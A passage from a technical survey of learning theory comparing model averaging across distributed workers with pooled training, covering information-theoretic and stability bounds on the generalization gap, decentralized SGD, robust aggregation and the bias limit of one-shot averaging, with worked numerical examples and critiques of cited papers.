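$$\mathbb{E}[\bar g] \le \frac{\tau}{K}\sqrt{\frac{2 B \log 2}{n}}.$$

With ten workers, 1,000 examples per worker, and a loss between 0 and 1, the generalization gap is at most 0.0022 if each worker's method is private with $\varepsilon = 1$. If each worker instead sends 100 parameters of 32 bits each, the bound is 0.105. A tighter limit always lowers the bound but doesn't necessarily improve the model, because with $B = 0$ the data have no influence on the model.

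For a pooled model stored in $B$ bits, the bound is $\tau\sqrt{2B\log 2/(nK)}$, which is $\sqrt K$ times larger than the bound for averaging. Sefidgaran and colleagues describe the result of Barnes and colleagues as smaller than its centralized counterpart by a factor of order $1/\sqrt K$, and this is true of the bounds.

### Compressing one worker's model

Rate-distortion theory studies how few bits are enough to describe something to within a given error, called the distortion. Sefidgaran, Gohari and colleagues (2022), in *Rate-Distortion Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Learning Algorithms*, brought it to the study of the generalization gap. Suppose a coarse copy $\hat w$ of a trained model has nearly the same expected gap, within $\Delta$. One can bound the copy's gap and add the difference:

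$$\mathbb{E}[g] \le \tau\sqrt{\frac{2\, I(\hat w; S)}{n}} + \Delta.$$

The copy exists only in the proof. Because it can be rounded or have noise added to it, it carries a finite amount of information even when the original carries an infinite amount.

For averaging, the argument runs as follows:

1. Write the averaged model's gap as the mean over workers of $L(\bar w) - \hat L_k(\bar w)$, where $\hat L_k(\bar w)$ is its average loss on shard $k$. It is then enough to bound this difference for one worker.
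2. Hold the other $K - 1$ models fixed. They trained on other shards and carry no information about shard $k$.
3. Replace $w_k$ by a coarse copy $\hat w_k$. The error $w_k - \hat w_k$ changes the average by only $(w_k - \hat w_k)/K$.
4. Pick the copy with the least information that changes the expected gap on shard $k$ by no more than $\Delta$, and apply the bound above with the $n$ examples of that shard.

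The result, in its simplest form, is

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar g] \le \max_k\, \tau\sqrt{\frac{2\, I(\hat w_k; S_k)}{n}} + \Delta.$$

Averaging $K$ models divides the error in each worker's copy by $K$, so the copy can be coarser. Storing a number between $-1$ and $1$ to within 0.01 takes about 6.6 bits. If the number will be averaged with nine others, an error of 0.1 is acceptable, which takes about 3.3 bits. With a hundred workers, an error of 1 is acceptable, so the copy can always be zero, which takes no bits.

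The square root in this bound contains $n$ where the single-algorithm bound has $nK$, because the proof treats each shard separately. This bound is smaller only if the coarser copy carries less than $1/K$ of the information. Sefidgaran and colleagues note that neither bound is better in general.

The Lipschitz bound $2G\sigma_0/K$ is an extreme case of the method, in which the copy of $w_k$ is the expected value of $w_k$. The copy then carries no information, and the entire bound is distortion.

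One of their illustrations relies on an assumption that only a constant loss satisfies for every pair of parameter vectors. They assume that the loss changes by at most a constant times the squared distance between two models, which would allow $K^2$ times as much distortion and give a bound that falls as $1/K^2$. But if the path between two models is divided into $N$ equal steps, the changes in loss along it add up to at most a constant times $1/N$. This goes to zero as $N$ grows, so the two models must have the same loss. An ordinary Lipschitz loss allows only $K$ times as much distortion.

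### The bound for support vector machines

A linear SVM gives an input $x$ the score $\langle x, w\rangle$ and predicts its label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, from the sign of the score. The population risk is the fraction of new examples it misclassifies. Sefidgaran and colleagues count a training example as an error if $y\langle x, w\rangle < \theta$, where $\theta$ is a chosen margin. The margin gap is the population risk minus the training error counted this way. Since this stricter count can only raise the training error, the margin gap is never larger than the ordinary generalization gap.

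They assume that inputs have length at most $\rho$ and that the workers' weight vectors have length at most 1. Apart from a constant factor and a much smaller term, the expected margin gap of the averaged model is then at most

$$\frac{\rho}{K\theta}\sqrt{\frac{\log(nK^{3/2})\;\log\big(\max\{K\theta/\rho,\, 2\}\big)}{n}}.$$

The copy in this proof comes from a random projection, which maps vectors into $m$ dimensions while roughly preserving their inner products. With the Johnson–Lindenstrauss method, the required $m$ grows as the inverse square of the allowed error. Averaging divides an error in one worker's score by $K$, so the allowed error is of order $K\theta$ and the required $m$ is proportional to $\rho^2/(K\theta)^2$, up to a logarithmic factor. Adding a little noise to the $m$ projected numbers limits their information to roughly $m$ times another logarithmic factor. The information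 therefore falls as $1/K^2$, and its square root falls as $1/K$.

For pooled training, Sefidgaran and colleagues use the same theorem with one worker and $nK$ examples. The information no longer falls with $K$, but the number of examples under the root rises to $nK$. Leaving out the factors that the bounds share and the logarithms that nearly cancel, the ratio of the averaged bound to the pooled bound is

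$$\frac{\frac{1}{K}\sqrt{\frac{\log K}{n}}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{nK}}} = \sqrt{\frac{\log K}{K}}.$$

Ignoring constants, the claimed advantage is a factor of 0.48 for ten workers and 0.21 for a hundred. The paper's abstract gives a weaker factor, $\log K/\sqrt K$.

The best known bound for pooled SVMs, which Sefidgaran and colleagues quote from Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen, is stronger than the one in this comparison. If the pooled SVM classifies every training example with a margin of at least $\theta$, its gap is at most of order

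$$\frac{\rho^2 \log(nK)}{nK\,\theta^2}.$$

For a fixed margin, and ignoring the logarithm, the pooled bound falls as $1/(nK)$, while the averaged bound falls as $1/(K\sqrt n)$. The pooled bound is therefore smaller when a pooled SVM can separate the data and the shards are large. Sefidgaran and colleagues restrict their claim to data that cannot be separated.

### One model, many bounds

In the Gaussian example averaging and pooling produce the same model, yet the worker-by-worker bound of Barnes and colleagues depends on how the points are divided. For 1,000 points with $\sigma^2 d = 1$:

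| Workers | Examples each | Upper bound | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.0448 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.0143 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.0050 | 0.002 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.0035 | 0.002 |

Every row describes the mean of the same 1,000 points. Someone who computed this mean on one machine could divide the points into 500 imaginary pairs and use the bound in the last row. The 13-fold drop in the bound therefore comes entirely from the proof.

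The square root makes the bound overestimate the gap in this example. The actual gap is nearly proportional to the information $I(\bar w; z_{k,i})$, but the bound is proportional to its square root, which is much larger when the information is small. The worker-by-worker proof moves the factor $1/K$ outside the root, so the root overestimates the gap less as the number of workers grows.

A large enough lower bound on the pooled gap could settle the comparison. Yagli and colleagues give lower bounds based on mutual information, but these are zero in the Gaussian example.

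Better proofs can remove averaging's apparent advantage. When the task is to estimate a Gaussian mean, the 2026 bound from Filatrella and colleagues for Lipschitz losses depends on $n$ and $K$ only through the total $nK$, so it is the same however the data are divided. In other recent work, Wang and colleagues extend the theory using conditional mutual information, and *Heterogeneity Matters even More in Distributed Learning* (2025) considers differences between the workers' data.

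### Margins and the length of the average

Another problem with the SVM bound is that the margin gap depends on the length of the weight vector, which does not affect the predictions. Averaging can shorten the vector considerably.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 100 workers have 100 examples each. The labels are coin flips, so every classifier is wrong on half of all new examples. The inputs are random vectors of length 1 in a space with so many dimensions that the training inputs are almost exactly perpendicular.

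For perpendicular inputs of equal length, the SVM weight vector is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label, and here that vector is scaled to length 1. The pooled model gives each of its 10,000 training examples a score of $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$ on the correct side. Each worker's model gives its own 100 examples a score of $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$, and the other workers' models score them near zero. Averaging over the 100 workers therefore gives every training example a score of $0.1/100 = 0.001$.

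The averaged weight vector is simply the pooled one divided by ten. Both models make identical predictions, with no training errors and half of new examples wrong, so both have an ordinary gap of 0.5. Now set the margin to $\theta = 0.005$:

| Model | Training error with margin | Population error | Margin gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Averaged | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

By the margin gap, averaging looks far better, even though the two classifiers are the same.

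The average of $K$ unit vectors in unrelated directions has length about $1/\sqrt K$, so a fair comparison would shrink the margin $\theta$ by the same factor. Replacing $\theta$ with $\theta/\sqrt K$ multiplies the averaged bound by $\sqrt K$, up to logarithmic factors, which cancels the whole advantage over pooled training. If the workers' vectors nearly coincide, as they might on an easy task with large shards, their average has length close to 1 and this objection is weak. The comparison is then between two upper bounds, as in the Gaussian case.

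### The digit experiment

Sefidgaran and colleagues also measured the generalization gap directly, with a margin of zero. At that margin, only the sign of a score counts, so the length of the weight vector doesn't matter. Their measurements are therefore better evidence for the claim than their bounds, which they computed for a margin of 0.2.

They trained SVMs to tell handwritten 1s from 6s in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. They varied the number of workers, giving each worker 100 examples in one series of runs and 300 in another. To allow curved boundaries between the classes, the SVMs used a Gaussian kernel approximated by 2,000 features. Training used SGD on one example at a time and stopped after 200 passes over the data, or earlier if the training risk fell below 0.001. For comparison, they trained one SVM on a dataset of size $nK$. They plotted averages over ten repetitions.

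The averaged model had the smaller generalization gap with both shard sizes, and other pairs of digits reportedly gave similar results. So the advantage over pooled training in this experiment was observed directly and does not depend on a loose bound.

The pooled SVM had the lower population risk, and the averaged model's risk fell more slowly as the number of workers grew. The averaged model's generalization gap was therefore smaller because it fit the training data worse, and the pooled SVM is the better choice of the two.

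The experiment also does not isolate the effect of splitting the data. All the SVMs used the same training settings, and the pooled model fit its training data more closely. Stopping the pooled model earlier or penalizing large weights more heavily would typically raise its training loss and reduce its gap without splitting the data. Comparing the models at equal training loss could show whether splitting has its own effect, since the model with the smaller gap would then also have the lower test loss.

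Sefidgaran and colleagues explain that if all workers use the same training method and the shard size stays fixed, the average $\bar w$ approaches the expected worker model $\mathbb{E}[w_1]$ as more workers join. This limit does not depend on the examples any worker drew, so it has the same expected loss on training and new data, and the gap goes to zero. The test loss approaches $L(\mathbb{E}[w_1])$, which depends on the shard size and the training method but not on the number of workers. In their experiment, the measured test loss moved towards this limit. Once the test loss is close to the limit, adding more workers of the same kind hardly improves the averaged model, whereas the pooled SVM still gains $n$ training examples with each one.

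## Stability bounds: the total number of examples is what counts

Stability bounds on the generalization gap come from how far the trained model moves when one training example changes. In the simplest case, they are the same for averaging as for pooled training, and they depend on the total number of examples, $nK$, and on how long training lasts. This suggests that splitting the data doesn't narrow the gap by itself, which information bounds left unclear.

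### Two definitions and a short proof

A randomized training method is $\varepsilon$-uniformly stable if, for any two training sets that differ in one example, the resulting models $w$ and $w'$ satisfy

$$\sup_z \, \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(w; z) - \ell(w'; z)] \le \varepsilon,$$

where the expectation runs over the method's own random choices. This is a demanding condition, because it has to hold for the worst pair of training sets and the worst test example $z$. Le Bars, Bellet and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Stability and Generalization Guarantees of the Decentralized SGD Algorithm*, use a milder one, on-average model stability. It averages over training sets and over the position of the changed example:

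$$\frac{1}{nK}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\,\big\|w - w^{(k,i)}\big\| \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $w^{(k,i)}$ is the model that results when a fresh draw $z'_{k,i}$ replaces example $i$ on worker $k$.

Either condition bounds the gap. By the leave-one-out expansion, the expected gap is the average over all $nK$ examples of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w; z'_{k,i}) - \ell(w^{(k,i)}; z'_{k,i})\big].$$

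The two models come from training sets that differ in one example, so under uniform stability each term, and therefore the gap, is at most $\varepsilon$. If the loss is Lipschitz with constant $G$, each term is also at most $G\,\|w - w^{(k,i)}\|$, so on-average model stability bounds the gap by $G\varepsilon$. The proof does not assume convexity and works for any training method, but finding $\varepsilon$ is harder.

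### Following one replaced example

Hardt and colleagues derived a stability bound for SGD on a single machine, and the argument extends to workers that take several local steps between averagings. It compares two training runs with the same starting point and the same random choices, on data that differ only in one example on worker $j$. At each step, every worker draws one example at random from its shard.

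At most steps, a worker uses the same example in both runs. If the loss is convex and smooth with constant $\alpha$, and $\eta \le 2/\alpha$, such a step never moves the two runs apart:

$$\big\|\,(w - \eta\nabla\ell(w; z)) - (w' - \eta\nabla\ell(w'; z))\,\big\| \le \|w - w'\|.$$

For example, on a parabola with curvature $a$, the step multiplies the distance by $|1 - \eta a|$, which is at most 1 when $a$ is between 0 and $\alpha$.

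Worker $j$ draws the replaced example with probability $1/n$. When it does, the two gradients differ by at most $2G$, so the distance grows by at most $2\eta G$. Worker $j$ therefore adds at most $2\eta G/n$ per step in expectation, and the other workers add nothing.

At the end of the round, the distance between the two averaged models is at most the mean of the workers' distances. Averaging divides worker $j$'s contribution by $K$, and later steps do not enlarge what remains. After $R$ rounds of $H$ steps, $T = HR$ steps per worker in all,

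$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\bar w - \bar w'\| \le \frac{2\eta G\,T}{nK}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\bar g] \le \frac{2G^2\,\eta T}{nK}.$$

If the step size varies, the sum of the step sizes replaces $\eta T$. The bound depends on $H$ and $R$ only through their product, so it is the same for one-round averaging as for averaging after every step. The argument also doesn't require the shards to come from the same distribution, though some other stability bounds contain a heterogeneity term.

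Hardt and colleagues give the same bound for one machine that takes $T$ steps on $nK$ examples. Suppose ten workers hold 1,000 examples each, with $G = 1$ and $\eta = 0.01$, and make five passes over their shards. Then $T = 5{,}000$ and the bound is 0.01, compared with 0.1 for one of these workers training alone.

The comparison depends, however, on whether "the same training" means the same number of steps or the same number of passes. A single machine that takes 5,000 one-example steps gets through only half of the pooled data. Five passes take 50,000 steps and raise its bound to 0.1, ten times the bound for averaging. With batches of ten examples, five passes take only 5,000 steps, and the bound returns to 0.01. The apparent advantage of averaging comes from taking fewer steps of the same size, which pooled training can also do.

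Lei, Sun and Liu (2023), in *Stability and Generalization for Minibatch SGD and Local SGD*, analyze workers that all draw from one shared dataset of $N$ examples. Each of the $K$ workers draws the replaced example with probability $1/N$ per step and contributes with weight $1/K$, so the expected change per step is $2\eta G/N$. With separate shards, only one worker can draw it, but with probability $1/n = K/N$, so the expected change, and therefore this bound, is the same.

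Lei and colleagues also bound the excess risk. For convex losses, the bound is of order $1/\sqrt N$, the best possible rate, and each worker needs only about $N/K$ steps. They state this for up to about $\sqrt N$ workers. But when workers take more than one local step, the paper's step-size condition allows the full speed-up only up to about $N^{1/4}/\sqrt{H-1}$ workers. Ignoring constants, this lowers the limit from 100 workers to 10 for $N = 10{,}000$ and $H = 2$.

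If the loss is strongly convex, each step pulls the two runs closer together, so the effect of the replaced example fades. However long training lasts, the bound is then of order $G^2/(\mu nK)$, where $\mu$ is the strong-convexity constant.

### When the loss is not convex

Without convexity, a gradient step can multiply the distance between the two runs by up to $1 + \eta\alpha$, and these factors compound over the steps. Hardt and colleagues limit this growth by shrinking the step size as $c/t$ at step $t$ and by using the fact that the two runs are identical until the machine first draws the replaced example. By then the steps are usually small. For a loss between 0 and 1, their bound for $N$ examples on one machine is, up to constants, $T^{q/(q+1)}/N$, with $q = \alpha c$.

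For distributed training, Le Bars and colleagues get

$$\frac{T^{q/(q+1)}}{n\,K^{1/(q+1)}}.$$

With $q = 1$, a hundred workers divide the bound by 10 instead of 100, because $K$ workers draw $K$ examples per step, and one of them draws the replaced example sooner than a single machine that draws one example per step. Le Bars and colleagues point out that pooled training with batches of $K$ examples would be a fairer comparison. The weaker rate is therefore not evidence that splitting the data hurts.

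### Workers without a server

In decentralized SGD there is no server. The workers form a network, and each one averages its model only with its neighbours' models:

$$w_k \leftarrow \sum_{l=1}^{K} W_{kl}\, w_l \; - \; \eta\,\nabla\ell(w_k; z).$$

The weight $W_{kl}$ is zero if workers $k$ and $l$ are not connected, and every row and column of $W$ adds up to 1. A worker can compute its gradient while its neighbours' models are still arriving. In another version, the workers take their gradient steps before averaging. In both versions, training ends with $K$ different models, and nobody normally computes their average.

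*Stability and Generalization of the Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Sun, Li and Wang, 2021) gave the first stability bounds for decentralized SGD. The bounds contain the usual term of order $T/(nK)$ and a second term that grows as the network becomes sparser. The second term does not shrink as the workers collect more data, and it becomes infinite if the network is disconnected. Two later groups reached similar conclusions, so poor connectivity seemed to harm generalization.

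Le Bars and colleagues showed that the extra term came from the proofs, which tracked how far the workers' models are from each other. That distance matters for reaching a low training loss, but the stability argument can do without it. If the replaced example is on worker $j$, the expected distance between worker $k$'s two models is at most

$$\frac{2\eta G}{n}\sum_{s=0}^{T-1} (W^s)_{kj},$$

where $(W^s)_{kj}$ is the weight that worker $j$'s model has in worker $k$'s after $s$ averagings. A change on a neighbour has a large effect and a change far away has a small one, but over all $j$ the weights add up to 1. Averaging over the position of the replaced example therefore gives $2G^2\eta T/(nK)$ again, for every worker and every network, as long as $\eta \le 2\min_k W_{kk}/\alpha$. The same bound holds for the average of the models. They also found a mistake in the earlier bound for nonconvex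 losses, where a term divided by $nK$ should have been divided by $n$ only.

The result even covers a network with no connections, which is suspicious. A worker that never communicates has learned from only $n$ examples, so it is unclear why its generalization gap should depend on $nK$.

Le Bars and colleagues compute the gap by subtracting the training risk over all $nK$ examples, most of which the lone worker did not train on. The lone worker's gap is $g_k$ on its own shard and zero on average on each of the others, so its overall gap is $g_k/K$. In the earlier Gaussian example with ten workers and 20 points each, a lone worker's gap is therefore 0.1, the same as the averaged model's, although its test loss is clearly higher.

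Measured against the worker's own shard, the gap does depend on the network. Setting $j = k$ in the formula above gives the bound $(2G^2\eta/n)\sum_s (W^s)_{kk}$. For 20 workers and 500 steps, in units of $2G^2\eta/n$:

| Communication | Bound, training risk over all shards | Bound, training risk over own shard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 500 |
| Ring, with weights of 1/3 | 25 | 30 |
| Everyone with everyone | 25 | 26 |

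Even a ring, where each worker has only two neighbours, removes nearly all of the penalty, so adding more communication beyond that helps far less.

Le Bars and colleagues also warn that their bound describes the worst case and may hide effects of the network in easier cases. They trained logistic regression with 20 workers for 500 steps, on two overlapping classes with a tenth of the labels flipped. With one example per worker, the generalization gap over all shards was smallest when the workers did not communicate. With ten examples each, the network made less difference. Communication is still worthwhile because only a connected network can reach a low training loss on all the data.

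### More averaging per step

If a sparse network mixes slowly, workers can average with their neighbours several times after each gradient step. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *Unveiling the Power of Multiple Gossip Steps* that the part of their bound due to imperfect mixing shrinks exponentially with the number of these "gossip" steps. They also conclude that a difference from pooled training remains even with infinitely many steps. In that limit, their bound for nonconvex losses falls with the number of workers $K$ as $K^{-1/(2q+2)}$, compared with $K^{-1}$ for pooled training in batches.

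This conclusion does not follow, because in a connected network, infinitely many gossip steps give every worker the exact average of all the models. The algorithm is then ordinary SGD on a batch with one example from each shard. The only remaining difference is between two upper bounds, one looser than the other.

Their experiment has a similar problem. They trained a small image classifier on 50 workers in a ring, and with 20 gossip steps it still had a higher training loss and a lower test accuracy than pooled training. But 20 steps on such a ring are far too few to approximate infinitely many. With weights of 1/3, they reduce the slowest-fading disagreement between the workers by only about 10%. The higher training loss also suggests that much of the shortfall was in optimization rather than generalization.

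### Does the guarantee hold for every worker at once?

The bounds so far are on expected values, and a single run can do much worse. Markov's inequality converts an expected bound into one that holds with probability $1 - \delta$, but multiplies it by $1/\delta$, which is 100 for 99% confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling High-Probability Generalization in Decentralized SGD*, replace this factor with $\log(1/\delta)$, which is less than 5 at the same confidence. For convex losses, they state a gap of order $1/\sqrt{nK}$ with high probability.

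The theorem applies to the average of the workers' final models, which a decentralized network does not normally compute. The chosen step size, $\eta = 1/\sqrt T$, also does not give the stated rate, because the bound still contains a network term proportional to $\eta^2 T/(1-\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is close to 1 for poorly connected networks. With this step size, the term stays constant however much data there is. A smaller step size, $\eta = T^{-3/4}$ with $T = nK$, would restore the rate up to logarithmic factors. But the step sizes would then add up to only $T^{1/4}$ instead of $\sqrt T$, so the model would learn much less in the same number of steps.

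Wang and colleagues bound the stability of one local model at a time, when an example in its own shard changes. One can extend a high-probability guarantee to all $K$ workers by allowing each a failure probability of $\delta/K$. With 100 workers and $\delta = 0.01$, this only doubles the logarithm in the bound. The rate is a bigger obstacle, because a worker's own training loss is an average over $n$ examples and fluctuates by order $1/\sqrt n$, not $1/\sqrt{nK}$. So the stated $1/\sqrt{nK}$ rate is not a guarantee for every worker at once. The bound of Le Bars and colleagues covers each worker, but only in expectation and against the training risk over all shards.

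In *Stability and Generalization for Decentralized Markov SGD*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) also report the $1/\sqrt{nK}$ order in expectation for both versions of the algorithm when each worker's successive examples depend on one another.

### How tight the bounds are

The comparison of averaging with pooled training has relied on upper bounds, and such bounds were misleading in the Gaussian example. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2026, first posted in 2025), Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues construct a case where the generalization gap is exactly proportional to the stability term.

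When $f$ of the $K$ workers are faulty, the server can limit their effect by averaging only the $K - f$ gradients that are closest together. This makes training less stable, because one changed example can change which gradients are averaged. Suppose three workers, one of them faulty, send gradients of 0, $-1$ and 0.99. The server averages the closest pair, 0 and 0.99. If a changed example moves the first gradient to $-0.01$, the closest pair becomes the first and second, and the model moves in the opposite direction.

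When the faulty workers have corrupted data but otherwise follow the algorithm, the stability bound for convex losses is

$$2G^2\eta T\left(\frac{f}{K-f} + \frac{1}{(K-f)\,n}\right),$$

and Boudou and colleagues prove that the worst-case stability really is of this order. For 15 workers with 100 examples each, three of them faulty, the first term in the bracket is 0.25 and the second 0.0008. More examples per worker do nothing to reduce the first term. The total number of examples is what counts only if the server takes an ordinary mean.

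In the construction, each worker has one example, and the gap equals the stability term divided by $4(K-f)$. A linear loss gives this ratio if one honest worker's example is random and all the others are fixed, since only one of the $K-f$ training examples can then contribute to the gap. In simulations with 15 workers and corrupted data, the rescaled bound closely matched the measured gap. With no faulty workers, however, the construction gives a gap at least $4K$ times smaller than the stability bound. It proves that the gap is proportional to the stability term, but not that the gap can be as large as the bound.

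For ordinary averaging, a simpler example does show this. Let the model be a single number $w$, starting at zero, with loss $\ell(w; z) = zw$, where $z$ is $G$ or $-G$ with equal probability. (Adding a constant keeps the loss positive over the range that training can reach.) The gradient is $z$ wherever the model is, so after $T$ steps the averaged model is $-\eta T \bar z$ on average over the workers' random draws, where $\bar z$ is the mean of all $nK$ examples. The constant aside, its population risk is zero, and its expected training risk is $-\eta T\,\mathbb{E}[\bar z^2]$. The expected gap is therefore exactly

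$$\mathbb{E}[\bar g] = \frac{G^2\,\eta T}{nK},$$

half the upper bound. A pooled model has the same gap after $T$ steps. So for convex losses in general, nobody can improve the bound by more than a factor of two, and here averaging and pooled training have equal gaps, not just equal bounds.

### Deep networks and many passes

A worst case that occurs for a linear loss may be a poor guide to how a deep network behaves when trained for many passes. The convex bound grows with every step, even after the model has stopped changing. It also does not depend on the labels. A model trained long enough to memorize random labels has a large generalization gap, so a bound that ignores the labels must be just as large for the same amount of training on real ones. Such a bound cannot explain why networks that can memorize random labels generalize well on real data.

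The nonconvex bound of Hardt and colleagues does allow many passes, because with $q = 1$ it stays small as long as $T$ is well below $N^2$. But it requires the step size to shrink as $c/t$, a schedule few people use to train networks. With $c = 1/\alpha$, the first million steps add up to only about 14 steps of size $1/\alpha$.

The best reply is to make the bound depend on how training goes. For a nonnegative smooth loss, the squared length of the gradient is at most $2\alpha$ times the loss, so an example the model already fits can hardly change the model. Lei and colleagues use this to replace the constant $G$ in the expected change per step with $\sqrt{2\alpha \hat L}$, where $\hat L$ is the current training risk. If the training risk falls as $1/t$, the terms for 10,000 steps add up to about 200 instead of 10,000. Random labels take longer to fit, so the training risk stays high and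 the bound is larger, as it should be. The refined bound of Le Bars and colleagues is similar but uses each worker's gradient on its own shard.

These results for distributed training apply to convex losses. Lei and colleagues prove a nonconvex version for pooled training in batches. In that version, a low training risk still reduces each new change, but every later step can multiply the earlier changes by $1 + \eta\alpha$. With $\eta\alpha = 0.01$, 10,000 steps can multiply the first change by about $10^{43}$, which no realistic training loss is small enough to offset.

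## Averaging reduces variance but not bias

Stability bounds limit the generalization gap but not the test loss. Statisticians usually judge averaging by how far the averaged model is from $w^*$, the model with the lowest population risk. By this measure, adding workers eventually stops helping, even though the generalization gap keeps shrinking.

### Two parts of the error

Suppose the workers use the same training method on independent shards of the same size. Their models differ, but all have the same expected value, $\mathbb{E}[w_1]$. The averaged model's expected squared distance from $w^*$ is then

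$$\mathbb{E}\|\bar w - w^*\|^2 = \frac{1}{K}\,\mathbb{E}\big\|w_1 - \mathbb{E}[w_1]\big\|^2 + \big\|\mathbb{E}[w_1] - w^*\big\|^2 .$$

The first term is a single worker's variance divided by $K$, because independent errors partly cancel when averaged. The second is the squared bias, which does not depend on $K$ because every worker has the same bias.

If the population risk is smooth with constant $\alpha$, the excess risk is at most $\alpha/2$ times the squared distance to $w^*$, because the gradient of the risk is zero at $w^*$.

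### Where the bias comes from

The sample mean is unbiased, and so is least squares when the true relationship is linear. Most other methods are biased at finite $n$ because the model that minimizes the training risk is a nonlinear function of the data.

An example from Tepavčević, Jakovetić and Savić (2026), in *One-shot Distributed Learning via Weighted Averaging with Server-side Information*, is small enough to check by hand. The input $x$ is 1 or 2 with equal probability, the response is $x^3$, and the model predicts $wx$. No slope fits both points, and the best compromise under squared loss is $w^* = 3.4$. If a fraction $q$ of a worker's inputs are 2s, its fitted slope is

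$$w = 5 - \frac{4}{1 + 3q}.$$

A worker with 60% 2s gets a slope of 3.571, and one with 40% gets 3.182. Their shares of 2s are off by the same amount in opposite directions, but the mean of their slopes, 3.377, is too low. Each increase in the share of 2s raises the slope by less than the one before, so a shortage of 2s lowers the slope more than an equal surplus raises it.

The size of this effect depends on the curvature and on the variance of $q$, which is proportional to $1/n$. The bias here is about $-0.576/n$, and a worker's variance is about $0.92/n$. The averaged slope therefore has a squared error of about

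$$\frac{0.92}{nK} + \frac{0.33}{n^2}.$$

With 100 examples per worker, the two terms are equal at about 280 workers.

### The limit near K = n

Zhang, Duchi and Wainwright (2012), in *Communication-Efficient Algorithms for Statistical Optimization*, proved a bound of this form for convex losses in general. They assume that each worker fully minimizes its training risk, that the population risk curves upwards at $w^*$, and that the second derivatives of the loss change smoothly near it. For constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ that depend on the problem, and leaving out smaller terms,

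$$\mathbb{E}\|\bar w - w^*\|^2 \le \frac{C_1}{nK} + \frac{C_2}{n^2}.$$

Pooled training has a squared error of order $1/(nK)$. With both constants set to 1 and $n = 100$:

| Workers | Variance term | Bias term | Averaged model | Pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 0.0101 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.0010 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.00011 | 0.00001 |

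The first tenfold increase in workers divides the averaged model's error by nine, while the last adds 90,000 examples but reduces the error by less than half. The turning point is near $K = n$, where the two terms are equal. A fixed total of $N$ examples can therefore be split among up to about $\sqrt N$ workers without worsening the rate.

Tepavčević and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so a tighter analysis cannot remove the limit. If a worker's bias is of order $1/n^a$, the averaged model's squared error is exactly of order $1/(nK) + 1/n^{2a}$, and averaging achieves the same order of error as pooled training only while $K$ is at most of order $n^{2a-1}$. The slope example has $a = 1$, so its limit is of order $n$. They also construct a problem with $a = 2$, where the limit is of order $n^3$. For an unbiased method such as the sample mean, $K$ has no limit.

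The limit can also be much lower. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the population risk curves twice as steeply to the left of its minimum as to the right. Random errors in the data move a worker's model about twice as far to the right as to the left, and the bias is about $0.2/\sqrt n$. The squared bias falls only as $1/n$, like the variance of a single worker, so averaging improves the squared error by at most a factor of about 16, whatever the number of workers or the shard size. Zhang and colleagues call the case pathological, since linear and logistic regression normally meet their smoothness condition.

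In practice, workers rarely minimize their training risk exactly. For workers that each make a single pass of SGD over their shard, Zhang and colleagues prove a bound of order $1/(nK) + 1/n^{3/2}$ when the risk is strongly convex. This bound guarantees the pooled rate only up to about $\sqrt n$ workers, which is 10 workers when each shard has 100 examples.

### Correcting the bias on each worker

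Changing how the models are combined does not help much when they all share the same error. *On Robust Aggregation for Distributed Data* (2025) replaces the mean with an aggregate that resists outliers, and the bias is still of order $1/n$.

Zhang and colleagues instead have each worker estimate its own bias. The worker trains one model $w_k$ on its whole shard and another, $v_k$, on a random fraction $r$ of it. If the bias of $w_k$ is about $b/n$, that of $v_k$ is about $b/(rn)$. The worker sends in

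$$\frac{w_k - r\,v_k}{1 - r},$$

in which the two biases cancel. In the slope example with $n = 100$ and $r = 1/2$, the expected slopes are about 3.3942 and 3.3885, and $2 \times 3.3942 - 3.3885$ is 3.4 to within rounding.

The correction lowers the bias term in the bound from $1/n^2$ to $1/n^3$, so averaging can keep the pooled rate up to about $n^2$ workers. But it requires a smoother loss and increases the variance. The constant in front of $1/(nK)$ grows from 2 to $(2 + 3r)/(1-r)^2$, which is 14 for $r = 1/2$ and about 2.8 for $r = 0.1$. A small $r$ keeps the variance down but makes the bias estimate less reliable, and Zhang and colleagues suggest choosing $r$ by cross-validation.

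In a test on a search engine's advertising data, with about 240 million examples and 740,000 parameters, the corrected average was substantially better than the plain one at predicting whether a user would click on an advertisement. Another remedy is one more round of communication, which *A Distributed One-Step Estimator* (Huang and Huo, 2015) uses to match pooled training asymptotically.

### When the number of parameters grows with the data

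The bound of Zhang and colleagues gives the rate but not the exact loss from splitting the data. Rosenblatt and Nadler (2015), in *On the Optimality of Averaging in Distributed Statistical Learning*, calculate that loss in two settings.

In one setting, the number of parameters $d$ and the number of workers stay fixed while the shards grow. Then

$$\frac{\|\bar w - w^*\|}{\|w_{\text{pool}} - w^*\|} \to 1 .$$

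With a large shard, a worker's error is nearly linear in the gradients of its examples at $w^*$:

$$w_k - w^* \approx -V^{-1}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla \ell(w^*; z_{k,i}),$$

where $V$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the population risk. Averaging these expressions over the workers gives the same expression for all $nK$ examples, which is the leading part of the pooled model's error. The difference appears only in smaller terms. For example, the leading bias is $\delta/n$ for the averaged model and $\delta/(nK)$ for the pooled one, where the vector $\delta$ depends on the problem.

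In the other setting, the number of parameters grows in proportion to the shard size, so that $d/n$ approaches a constant $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. For linear models with Gaussian inputs and small $\kappa$,

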